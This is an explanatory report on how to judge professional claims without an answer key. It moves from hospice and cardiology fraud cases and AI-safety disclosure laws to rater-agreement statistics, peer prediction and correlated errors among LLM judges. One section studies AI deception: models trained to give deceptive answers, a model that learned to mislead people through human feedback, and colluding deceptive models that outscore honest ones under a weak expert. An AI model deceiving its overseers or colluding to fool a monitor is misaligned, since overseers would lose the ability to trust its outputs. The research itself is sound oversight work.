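The case for the Eleventh Circuit's rule rests on what the doctor certifies, which is his judgement about the normal course of an illness. Medicare's administrators concede that predicting life expectancy "is not an exact science". A government witness who had run the contractor's medical reviews accepted that two doctors could make different forecasts without either being right or wrong. If a jury could call a forecast false because it found another doctor more convincing, "false" would mean "less persuasive". The government objected that, under this rule, hospices with sloppy admissions could escape liability by finding an expert to defend each forecast afterwards. The court answered, "That may well be", and left the problem to Congress and the Medicare agency.

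The strongest argument on the other side is that the Act's knowledge requirement already protects doctors who make honest mistakes, so there is no need to stretch the meaning of "false" to shield them. This is persuasive about liability, but it doesn't explain what makes a forecast false when competent doctors can differ over it. The Third Circuit's argument about the documents is stronger. "The records support this forecast" is a separate claim from "I believe this forecast", and an independent reader can dispute it without knowing what the doctor believed. Even for that claim, the Eleventh Circuit would ask only whether the forecast was a reasonable interpretation of the records.

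So the disagreement is partly about how much a professional claims by signing. The same question applies to the skin-lesion system from the start of the report. "I judge this lesion benign" and "this photograph shows a benign lesion" can come from the same examination, but a dermatologist's disagreement is stronger evidence against the second statement.

### A blocked artery is a fact

Some medical judgements describe a condition that exists regardless of what doctors think. Richard Paulus, a cardiologist in Kentucky, placed stents, small tubes that hold arteries open, in patients whose scans he said showed severe blockages. Prosecutors argued that he exaggerated the blockages so that he could bill for unnecessary procedures, for instance by recording 80% where the scan showed 30%. A jury convicted him of health care fraud and of making ten false statements.

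The trial judge set the verdict aside. DBL Law's *United States v. Paulus* (2020) recounts that he ruled the degree of blockage on a scan to be a matter of opinion, and noted that even the government's experts had disagreed about many of the same patients. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, reinstated the conviction in 2018. In Justia's summary, *United States v. Paulus* (2018), the degree of blockage is "a fact capable of proof", and a doctor who deliberately inflates what he sees has lied.

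An artery has an actual width, so when two cardiologists read the same artery as 40% and 60% blocked, at least one of them is wrong. Their disagreement shows how hard scans are to read, and an honest doctor could be off by a similar amount. But the government alleged that Paulus repeatedly saw one degree of blockage and wrote down another.

*AseraCare* and *Paulus* are compatible on this view, and the Eleventh Circuit said as much. It read the Sixth Circuit as upholding a conviction for misrepresenting facts, not for giving opinions. In the lesion sentence, "benign" is like the blockage because a pathologist can examine the tissue. When a doctor signs a forecast that a patient has six months to live, the patient's body contains no corresponding fact to examine.

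The same appeals court overturned Paulus's conviction in March 2020 because the government had failed to give him a letter with the results of an independent review that a hospital had paid for (Mealey's, 2020). The ruling was about the fairness of his trial, so it did not change the principle that blockage is a fact. But the case is no longer a proven example of a doctor lying about blockage.

### The split after 2020

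On 22 February 2021, the Supreme Court declined to review *Care Alternatives*, which left the appeals courts divided on the standard for proving falsity, according to Lathrop GPM's *Supreme Court Declines To Clarify the Standard for Proof of Falsity* (2021). The Court does not appear to have resolved the question since, so in 2026 the weight of a contrary expert's opinion still depends on where the case is heard and what the relevant payment rule requires the doctor to certify.

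A plaintiff who shows that a certification was false must also show that the falsehood mattered to the government's decision to pay. According to Justia's *Druding v. Care Alternatives* (2023), the trial judge in the former employees' case ruled for the hospice again, this time finding no evidence that the poorly documented certifications had affected that decision. The Third Circuit reversed that ruling too.

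Troutman Pepper (2021), a law firm advising health care providers, predicted that legal disputes would shift from whether a claim was false to what the defendant knew. Two years later, the Supreme Court considered the question of knowledge in a case about drug prices.

### What the signer actually believed

Pharmacies run by the supermarket groups SuperValu and Safeway had to report their "usual and customary" prices to government health programmes. Many customers paid discounted prices, but the pharmacies reported higher ones. The phrase "usual and customary" was somewhat ambiguous, and a lower court held that this defeated the case against the pharmacies. Under its ruling, it did not matter what their executives believed when they submitted the claims, as long as a reasonable person could have read the phrase as the pharmacies later did.

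Justice Thomas wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023) that knowledge under the False Claims Act depends on what the defendant actually believed when submitting the claim, not on what an objectively reasonable person might have believed. A defence that lawyers work out afterwards does not prove what the defendant believed then.

Thomas compared the pharmacies to a driver who sees a sign that reads "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". He may not know from the words alone how fast is too fast. But if a police officer told him that morning that anything over 50 miles an hour is unreasonable, and all the cars around him are doing 48, he may know very well what the sign means despite its vague wording.

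The decision concerned only knowledge, so it did not resolve the hospice courts' disagreement about falsity. Both requirements are needed to tell some cases apart. Suppose two doctors each certify a patient whom no reasonable doctor would call terminally ill. One misread the chart in good faith, while the other read it correctly and signed to meet a quota. Both certifications are false, even by the Eleventh Circuit's test, but only the second doctor knew it. The first could still be liable if he had consciously ignored a serious risk of error. The Eleventh Circuit had said that a court may infer a knowing violation when no reasonable doctor could agree with a forecast. After *SuperValu*, that inference is best understood as evidence about the doctor's belief, which he can try to rebut.

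The rule also works against an insincere doctor. If he thought his patient would live for years, he cannot disprove his knowledge by finding an expert to testify that six months was a reasonable estimate.

### Statements by AI developers about their own risks

Lawmakers have begun to write such rules for AI developers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It forbids them to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also must not mislead about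 whether they follow their published safety framework.

The ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so the exception does not cover a company that sincerely calls a model safe after testing it carelessly, or one that has respectable test results but privately disbelieves them. Under the False Claims Act, by contrast, a careless but honest speaker is liable only if the carelessness amounts to recklessness. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation and apply only to the large developers.

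Suppose a large developer announces, "We believe that this model poses little catastrophic risk, because outside specialists tested it for a month." If the specialists had only two days, the supporting fact is false, as in the *Omnicare* example of a television executive who falsely claims to use patented technology. The attorney general would still have to show that the difference was material. The ban covers what the company says about its models, so a false confidence figure in a model's reply to a user would not by itself violate the ban.

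The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would similarly have barred large developers from *knowingly* making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the safety documents the act requires. It made the developer's knowledge part of the prohibition, whereas California's law makes good faith an exception. New York later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, so the June 2025 wording is not a reliable guide to what developers will have to prove or avoid when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

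### Signing what an AI system drafted

A professional who signs an AI system's draft makes its claims her own. The clearest rulings on this so far concern lawyers. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that its contents are sound to the best of her knowledge and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". She therefore vouches that she has made a reasonable inquiry, as well as that she believes the contents are sound.

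In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a filing and cited court decisions that did not exist. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without checking the decisions. Judge Kevin Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool for assistance is not inherently improper, but that the rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Like the hospice doctor with the stack of papers, LoDuca had not made the judgement that his signature reported.

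Reading the draft and agreeing with it would fix that fault, but some certificates require the signer to confirm more than agreement. The federal hospice rule requires the doctor to confirm, in a statement directly above the signature, that he or she "composed the narrative" after reviewing the patient's record or examining the patient. If an AI system wrote the narrative and the doctor only approved it, that statement is false on its ordinary reading, even if the doctor studied the whole record and the forecast is sound.

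## Grading experts when there is no answer key

The hospice courts disagreed about how much one doctor's contrary opinion proves about another doctor's forecast. Statisticians have studied a version of this problem in which several people judge the same cases and nobody knows the right answers. They can measure how often the raters agree and, under some assumptions, use the disagreements to estimate how often each rater is wrong. Economists and psychologists have added ways to reward people for answering honestly when nobody can check their answers. Most of these methods assume that raters make different mistakes, but AI models used as raters often make the same ones.

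### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two dermatologists look at the same 100 photographs of skin lesions and call each lesion either benign or suspicious. They both say "benign" for 80 photographs and "suspicious" for 10, and they split on the other 10, five each way. They agree on 90% of the photographs, but they would often agree by chance because each of them says "benign" 85 times. If they had each assigned their verdicts at random in the same proportions, we would expect both to say "benign" for 72.25% of the photographs (0.85 × 0.85) and "suspicious" for 2.25% (0.15 × 0.15), for a total agreement of 74.5%.

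The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for this in 1960. *Cohen's kappa* compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.745}{1 - 0.745} \approx 0.61$$

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce.

Raters can have a high kappa and still be inaccurate. If both dermatologists learned from the same textbook that a regular border means a harmless lesion, they will both wrongly call every smooth-edged melanoma harmless. Their disagreements do put an upper limit on their accuracy. When two people give different answers to a yes/no question, one of them is wrong, so the 10 photographs they disagreed on account for 10 errors in their 200 readings, and their average accuracy is at most 95%. Their agreement on the other 90 photographs doesn't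 guarantee that any of those readings are correct, because they could both be wrong about all of them.

### Estimating errors from disagreements

When two raters disagree, their answers alone don't show which of them is wrong. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate each rater's error rates when there are more raters, using several anaesthetists' assessments of the same patients. Their method, a *latent class model*, treats the true diagnosis as a hidden category and looks for the error rates that best explain everyone's answers. The standard version assumes that raters err independently. For example, one doctor's chance of missing a melanoma must be the same whether or not a colleague missed it.

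Take three dermatologists, Ames, Bell and Cole, who err independently and are each as likely to err on a benign lesion as on a malignant one. Ames and Bell agree when they are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are $p_A$ and $p_B$, they agree with probability

$$g_{AB} = p_A p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$$

The algebra is easier with $a = 2p - 1$, which is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for a rater who is always right. The equation then becomes $2g_{AB} - 1 = a_A a_B$, and the other two pairs have equations of the same form.

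| Pair | Agreement, $g$ | $2g - 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ames and Bell | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Ames and Cole | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Bell and Cole | 0.62 | 0.24 |

Multiplying Ames's two products and dividing by the one that leaves him out gives

$$a_A = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.36}{0.24}} \approx 0.85$$

which is an accuracy of about 0.92. Dividing 0.48 and 0.36 by 0.85 gives the values for Bell and Cole, whose accuracies come to about 0.78 and 0.71. No one has consulted a biopsy.

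The estimates can also help decide individual cases. Suppose half of the lesions are benign, and Ames says "benign" where Bell and Cole say "suspicious". A majority vote would label the lesion suspicious, but under the model it has a 58% chance of being benign, because Ames errs much less often than the other two.

The agreement figures have a second solution, in which Ames is right 8% of the time, Bell 22% and Cole 29%. Three people who are usually wrong about a yes/no question agree just as often as three who are usually right. An analyst needs an outside assumption to rule out this second solution. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies the Dawid-Skene model to AI judges (language models that grade other models' answers) and picks the solution that agrees with the majority votes.

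In practice, there may be dozens of raters, and they may miss melanomas more often than they raise false alarms. Dawid and Skene handled this with expectation-maximisation. A program typically starts by treating the majority vote as the truth and works out each rater's error rates against it. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each diagnosis, giving better raters more weight, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

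Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed in 1980 that even two tests are enough if an analyst gives both to two populations with different rates of disease. In one population, two yes/no tests produce four combinations of results. Their proportions must sum to one, so only three can vary independently. The analyst has five unknowns, which are the disease rate and each test's rates of missed cases and false alarms. A second population adds three proportions but only one unknown, its own disease rate, making six proportions for six unknowns. The method also assumes that each test errs at the same rates in both populations.

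Suppose that Ames and Bell trained at the same clinic and misread some of the same lesions. Their accuracies stay the same, but the shared errors raise their agreement from 0.74 to 0.80. The formula therefore raises its estimate of Ames's accuracy to about 0.97 and Bell's to 0.82, and it lowers Cole's to 0.69, though he has done nothing differently. In the disputed case, the model's confidence that the lesion is benign rises from 58% to 79%.

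The three agreement figures can't reveal this, because three equations with three unknowns will usually fit exactly. The formula breaks down only when Ames and Bell agree more than about 83% of the time, which puts Ames's accuracy above 100%. A fourth rater would help, since four raters produce six agreement figures for four unknowns, and those figures might conflict. But if all four judge a lesion by its border, the model can fit perfectly and still be wrong about the disease. Its hidden category is then "regular border", and its accuracy estimates measure how well the raters spot a regular border.

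### Experts with a track record

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that weights experts by their answers to other questions. Before asking about the unknown quantity, an analyst asks each expert perhaps 10 or 20 questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each question, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

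The analyst then gives each expert two scores. The calibration score is the probability that an expert with sound ranges would, by chance, do at least as badly as this expert did. Over 20 questions, an expert with sound ranges should miss about two, and would miss eight or more only about four times in 10,000. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, because anyone can avoid misses by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

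*Cross validation for the Classical Model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared forecasts using these weights with a plain average of the experts' forecasts in 33 professional studies. The weighted forecasts did better in 32 studies when Colson and Cooke scored both on the questions used to set the weights, but that test favors the weighted forecasts. When they set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested on the rest, the weighted forecasts still did better in 26 studies. They did better because they were more informative, even though they were less well calibrated than the plain average on the new questions.

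This is decent evidence that skill on some questions with known answers carries over to others. The method's users need it to carry over to questions without known answers, which Colson and Cooke could not test. There is particular reason to doubt that it does for skin lesions, because a dermatologist may be good at reading the worrying lesions that doctors biopsy and still be no better than her colleagues at spotting the rare melanoma that looks harmless.

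### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

Unlike Cooke's method, which takes the experts' answers as given, *peer prediction* tries to give people a reason to answer honestly. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005, in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. An organiser pays each rater according to how well her report predicts another rater's report. The organiser turns the first rater's report into a forecast of the second's and grades it with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster expects the best score by giving the true probability.

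Suppose half of the lesions in a file are malignant, and two dermatologists, Dunn and Ellis, each read a photograph correctly 80% of the time, independently of each other. Dunn sees a lesion that looks suspicious to her. The chance that it looks suspicious to Ellis too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. If Dunn reports "suspicious", the organiser forecasts a 68% chance that Ellis will say the same, and if she reports "benign", a 32% chance that Ellis will say "suspicious". Dunn's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to whatever Ellis says. If Ellis is honest, Dunn can expect these scores:

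$$\text{honest: } 0.68\ln 0.68 + 0.32\ln 0.32 \approx -0.63$$

$$\text{dishonest: } 0.68\ln 0.32 + 0.32\ln 0.68 \approx -0.90$$

So Dunn does better by being honest, and Ellis does too if Dunn is honest. Game theorists call this an equilibrium because neither can gain by changing only her own behaviour.

Honest reporting is not the only equilibrium. Suppose both dermatologists report "benign" for every photograph without looking. The organiser forecasts a 68% chance that Ellis will say "benign", and she always does, so Dunn scores ln 0.68, or about −0.39, every time, which is better than she would do by reporting honestly. If Dunn alone switched to "suspicious", her score would drop to −1.14, so this is an equilibrium too. According to *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026), one weakness of peer prediction is that an uninformative equilibrium can score at least as well as honesty.

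The scheme also fails if the statistic that sets a rater's score is independent of what she observed. Koren had a team of AI agents draft a peer-prediction scheme for honest course grades. The team's automated reviewer rejected the draft, which scored each grader with a statistic that didn't depend on the grader's own observation. A grader could therefore do at least as well by reporting the same thing every time.

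Peer prediction in its original form requires the organiser to know how common malignant lesions are and how accurately people read them. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, got round this by asking each respondent two questions: what is your answer, and what share of the others will give each answer? A respondent who chooses answer $k$ and predicts shares $y_j$ scores

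$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha\sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the share of people who gave answer $j$, $\bar{y}_j$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for it, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets how much the predictions count. The first term rewards an answer that turns out more common than people predicted. The second rewards accurate predictions.

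Suppose a survey asks dermatologists whether they would want a certain kind of mole removed from their own skin. There is no right answer to look up. Thirty per cent say yes, and they predict that 35% of their colleagues will agree. Those who say no predict that 15% will say yes. The geometric mean of the predictions is about 19% for yes and 78% for no. A "yes" therefore scores ln(0.30/0.19), or about 0.44, and a "no" scores ln(0.70/0.78), or about −0.11. With $\alpha$ at 1, the predictions lower the scores of those who said yes by 0.01 and of those who said no by 0.07.

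The minority did well because people treat their own opinions as evidence of what others think. Someone who would have the mole removed expects "yes" to be more common than the average person predicts, and someone who would leave it alone expects the same of "no". Each therefore expects to score best by giving her true opinion, even if she believes she is in the minority. Prelec's proof assumes a very large crowd whose members start with the same expectations and draw the same conclusions from the same opinions.

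This scoring method also has uninformative equilibria. If everyone tosses a coin to choose an answer and predicts an even split, then in a large crowd both answers score zero, and nobody gains by being the only one to change. When $\alpha$ is 1, the scores always add up to zero, so an honest crowd does no better on average.

### The surprisingly popular answer

People's predictions of how others will answer can also help to pick an answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, recommend choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

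Suppose a crowd is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% say yes. The majority is wrong, because the capital is Harrisburg. But 40% said no when the crowd predicted, on average, that only 25% would, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is right. People who know the capital is Harrisburg can guess that many others will say Philadelphia, while people who believe it is Philadelphia have no reason to expect much disagreement.

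Asking people how confident they are would not reliably correct the vote, because someone who thinks Pennsylvania's capital is Philadelphia may be as sure as someone who knows it is Harrisburg. Prelec and colleagues prove that their rule gives the best answer under conditions where the most popular answer and the most confident one can both be wrong. According to MIT News, they tested it on state capitals, general knowledge, art prices and dermatologists' diagnoses. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than voting weighted by confidence.

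The rule works only if some people in the crowd know the answer. Seung, quoted by PsyPost, says it assumes that the specialist knowledge exists but makes no assumption about who has it. If a type of melanoma looks harmless to every dermatologist, none of them can predict that their colleagues will miss it. The rule can also fail when a false belief is new. Suppose a mistaken paper persuades 20% of dermatologists that a harmless mark is dangerous, and the rest, who have not heard of it, predict that only 3% will say so. The false answer is then surprisingly popular, so the rule selects it.

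Language models' answers can be combined in a similar way without asking the models for predictions. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) uses many sampled answers to estimate how each model's answer predicts the others', then chooses among the answers based on those estimates. The estimates can be very precise because it is easy to sample many answers, but they only describe how the models' answers relate to each other, not to the truth.

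### Peer prediction for language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to grade and train language models. The aim is to assess models more capable than any available judge, since a capable model can learn to fool a weak judge.

In their method, one model's answer serves as a clue to another's. A third model, which they call the expert although it may be much weaker, reads a few earlier questions with answers and then the new question. The program measures how probable the expert finds the second model's exact answer, first without seeing the first model's answer and then with it. The score for model $s$ adds up the improvement over every other model $t$ and every expert $j$:

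$$S_s = \sum_{t}\sum_{j}\left[\log P_j(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P_j(A_t)\right]$$

If seeing the clue raises the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the model that supplied the clue scores ln 10, or about 2.3.

Subtracting the second term removes the reward for saying "benign" every time. If all the models always give the same answer and the expert knows this, the clue adds nothing, so it scores zero. Under this formula, Dunn and Ellis would each average about 0.07 for honest readings and zero for constant ones.

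Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models and experts start with the same expectations about how answers are related, everyone answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher average score. A second theorem shows that if their expectations differ, honesty is still approximately the best policy as long as the pools of models and experts are large and representative.

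In these theorems, a model is "honest" if it reports the answer it actually arrived at, even if that answer is wrong. Another equilibrium can also score as well as honesty, which weakens the guarantee. If every model always swapped "benign" and "suspicious", and the expert had learned to expect the swap, each answer would predict the others exactly as well as before. The same ambiguity produced two sets of accuracies for Ames, Bell and Cole.

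For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues assembled 37,079 questions in 85 subjects and used the answer keys only to check the results. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer those with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Training on an ordinary AI judge's ratings worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

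They also tested whether the scores could tell honest models from models instructed to give false but convincing answers. Ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the models were over 100 times larger than the expert, and the gap seemed to help. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert cannot solve the problem itself and must rely on the clue, so a misleading clue harms its predictions more and lowers the deceiver's score further. The pattern also held for a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without being told to.

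The scores were much less useful for identifying correct answers. With a half-billion-parameter expert, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19. With a 7-billion-parameter expert it was −0.16, so higher-scoring answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. The correlation for an AI judge of the same size was 0.24. Qiu and colleagues note that correlations with a yes/no outcome tend to be low, but that does not explain a negative one. When they averaged scores and accuracy over whole topics, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

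The theorems cover deception by one model acting alone, but not by models working together. In a test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive models scored higher than the honest ones once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, the honest models still scored higher at that point, and results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Users would therefore need to know which expert to choose, and Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several on a small set of tasks that do have an answer key.

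### Models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that they often gave the same wrong answers. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even when different companies had built them.

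The usual way to express the cost is to ask how many independent raters would carry the same amount of information. For $k$ raters whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\rho}$, the answer is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine amounted to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges with the same individual accuracy.

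Kohli used the majority verdict of 100 people as the answer key, so some of the models' answers marked wrong on ambiguous sentences may be defensible readings. This can't account for the whole effect, because the nine models still amounted to only 2.7 independent judges on the sentences where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed.

Newer models still tend to make the same errors as one another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. A separate panel of ten judgements from small open models had an error correlation of only 0.21 and was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges,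 but its members were far less accurate. Hossain and colleagues warn that these equivalents measure information and do not predict how often a majority vote will be right. For example, the three strong models together were right 93% of the time, while a larger mixed panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges was right slightly less often.

Shared errors also show up in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It gives the typical range among human forecasters as 0.1 to 0.3.

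These correlations are large enough to distort the estimates in the three-dermatologist example. If Ames's and Bell's errors have a correlation of about 0.28, half of what Hossain and colleagues measured among the three leading models, the two doctors' agreement rises from 0.74 to 0.80. When Kohli applied the Dawid-Skene model to the nine judges, it got 70.7% of the sentences right, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On a different reasoning task, it did slightly better than the vote, 89.5% to 88.7%.

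*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) accounts for the dependence between judges with an Ising model, which lets each judge's vote depend directly on the others'. This can keep two judges with the same habits from counting as two independent votes. However, Kohli doubts that any weighting can recover much from a panel that holds only about two votes' worth of information. Even methods that learned the weights from the answer key closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, excluding one method that was too unstable to rely on.

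Peer prediction is vulnerable for a different reason. It rewards an answer for how well it predicts other models' answers, so a mistake that two models share scores well. Qiu and colleagues repeated their deception test with models from three different families, and peer prediction still worked. That is reassuring about deception, since a model told to invent a falsehood is unlikely to invent the same one as another model. It is less reassuring about honest errors, because Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies share them.

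### What a few known answers add

If raters err independently, we can tell from their disagreements which of them err more often. If they care about their scores and do not collude, peer prediction and Prelec's truth serum give them a reason to report what they think. No method that uses only the raters' answers can detect an error they all share. Suppose every dermatologist and every model treats a regular border as proof that a lesion is harmless. Kappa will be high, the latent class model will estimate near-perfect accuracy for all of them, peer prediction will reward them for agreeing, and "malignant" will never be the surprisingly popular answer for a smooth-edged melanoma.

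*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows this mathematically. If the raters' errors can depend on each other in any way, the true share of positive cases, such as melanomas, could be anything from 0 to 100% whatever the panel reports, because the reports might have no connection with the truth. Assuming that a positive case gets at least as many positive reports as a negative one does not help, because both could still get the same number.

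Outside evidence about the panel's accuracy changes this, even if it is rough. Suppose the panel calls a share $w$ of lesions suspicious, and tests against biopsies have shown that it flags at least a share $a$ of melanomas and clears at least a share $b$ of harmless lesions. Then the true share of melanomas, $\theta$, must satisfy

$$\frac{w + b - 1}{b} \le \theta \le \frac{w}{a}$$

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. If the panel flags 30% of the lesions in a specialist clinic, catches at least 80% of melanomas and clears at least 90% of harmless lesions, then between 22% and 37.5% of the lesions are melanomas. The raters' errors can be as closely related as they like. The biopsied lesions do have to be representative of the rest, which is the same doubt that hangs over Cooke's method.

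Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share, before relying on their votes elsewhere. In their tests, 100 examples with known answers were enough to choose a voting rule for each new set of questions. This method led them to choose a plain majority vote for each of eight sets of human-checked factual claims.

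## Experiments on people's reports about themselves

Other dermatologists can help grade a colleague's diagnosis, but not her claim that the lesion's border led her to it. Psychologists have tested such claims by changing something that sways people's choices, asking them why they chose as they did, and comparing their answers with what was changed.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which an interviewer asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said it had not.

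In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later answered questions such as one asking them to name a detergent. Across eight such questions, learning the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

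The students' reasons may have been true. About half of the students who gave an expected answer would have given it without the cue, and for the others the cue may have worked only because they already knew the brand well. Nisbett and Wilson concede that people in their studies may often have been right that something else mattered more. A reason that names the main influence but omits a smaller one is incomplete, which is a less serious fault than being false.

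An experiment with filmed interviews of a college teacher gives a clearer case of a false reason. Half of the viewers saw him behave warmly and half coldly, but his appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both films. Most who saw the warm version found these features attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group insisted that the features had made them dislike the teacher, and denied that disliking him had affected how they saw the features. They had cause and effect backwards, since features common to both films cannot explain why one group liked him less.

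### Observers who give the same reasons

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own responses by judging what would plausibly cause such a response, as an observer would. If so, observers should give the same explanations. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked women to read a job applicant's file. They varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each judgement. Observers who had never seen the file guessed how such details would affect them.

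The actual effect of each detail was the difference in judgement between readers who saw it and readers who did not. The table shows the correlations of the readers' reports with the observers' guesses and with the actual effects.

| Judgement | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
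| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were right about intelligence, where everyone knows that a good academic record counts, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). Both groups did about equally badly on the other three judgements. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. The readers showed no sign of what philosophers call *privileged access*, which is information about oneself that an outside observer with the same behavioural record would lack. Researchers now make similar comparisons with AI systems.

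The comparison is a good design, but the results are weaker than they look because each correlation rests on only five details. With five points, a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.86 to 0.90. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller reanalysed the data in 1978 and concluded that the readers did have some access to the causes of their judgements. *Unconscious influences on decision making*, a 2014 review by Newell and Shanks, describes later experiments that also found people can predict their own responses better than observers can.

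### What people can report

The best-known reply is *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980). In their theory, whatever people attend to stays briefly in short-term memory, and people who think aloud while working put it into words. People who answer afterwards have to retrieve it from long-term memory, and some of it is lost. If they are asked about something they never attended to, they can only infer an answer.

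By this reasoning, the shoppers could not have reported how position affected their choice of stockings, because the effect appears only when someone compares many shoppers' choices, and none of them had done so. Ericsson and Simon also complained that experimenters often asked too late, but that objection is weaker here because the interviewer asked the shoppers for their reasons when they announced their choices.

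Both sides cite a puzzle devised by the psychologist Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and used it as a pendulum within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third said that his hint had helped. Some had also seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that instead. Ericsson and Simon point out that people who remembered the solution arriving in one step did not report the hint, while everyone who remembered several steps did. This fits their view that a passing thought may leave no memory to report. It doesn't explain why people credited the useless hint, unless those people were inferring a plausible cause, as Nisbett and Wilson had said.

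Reports made during a task tend to match what people do. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This does not prove that the stated rules produced the choices. Reports also leave things out, because practice makes some steps automatic, so they no longer pass through attention, and because people talk less under a heavy mental load. Ericsson and Simon therefore treat what a report contains as better evidence than what it omits.

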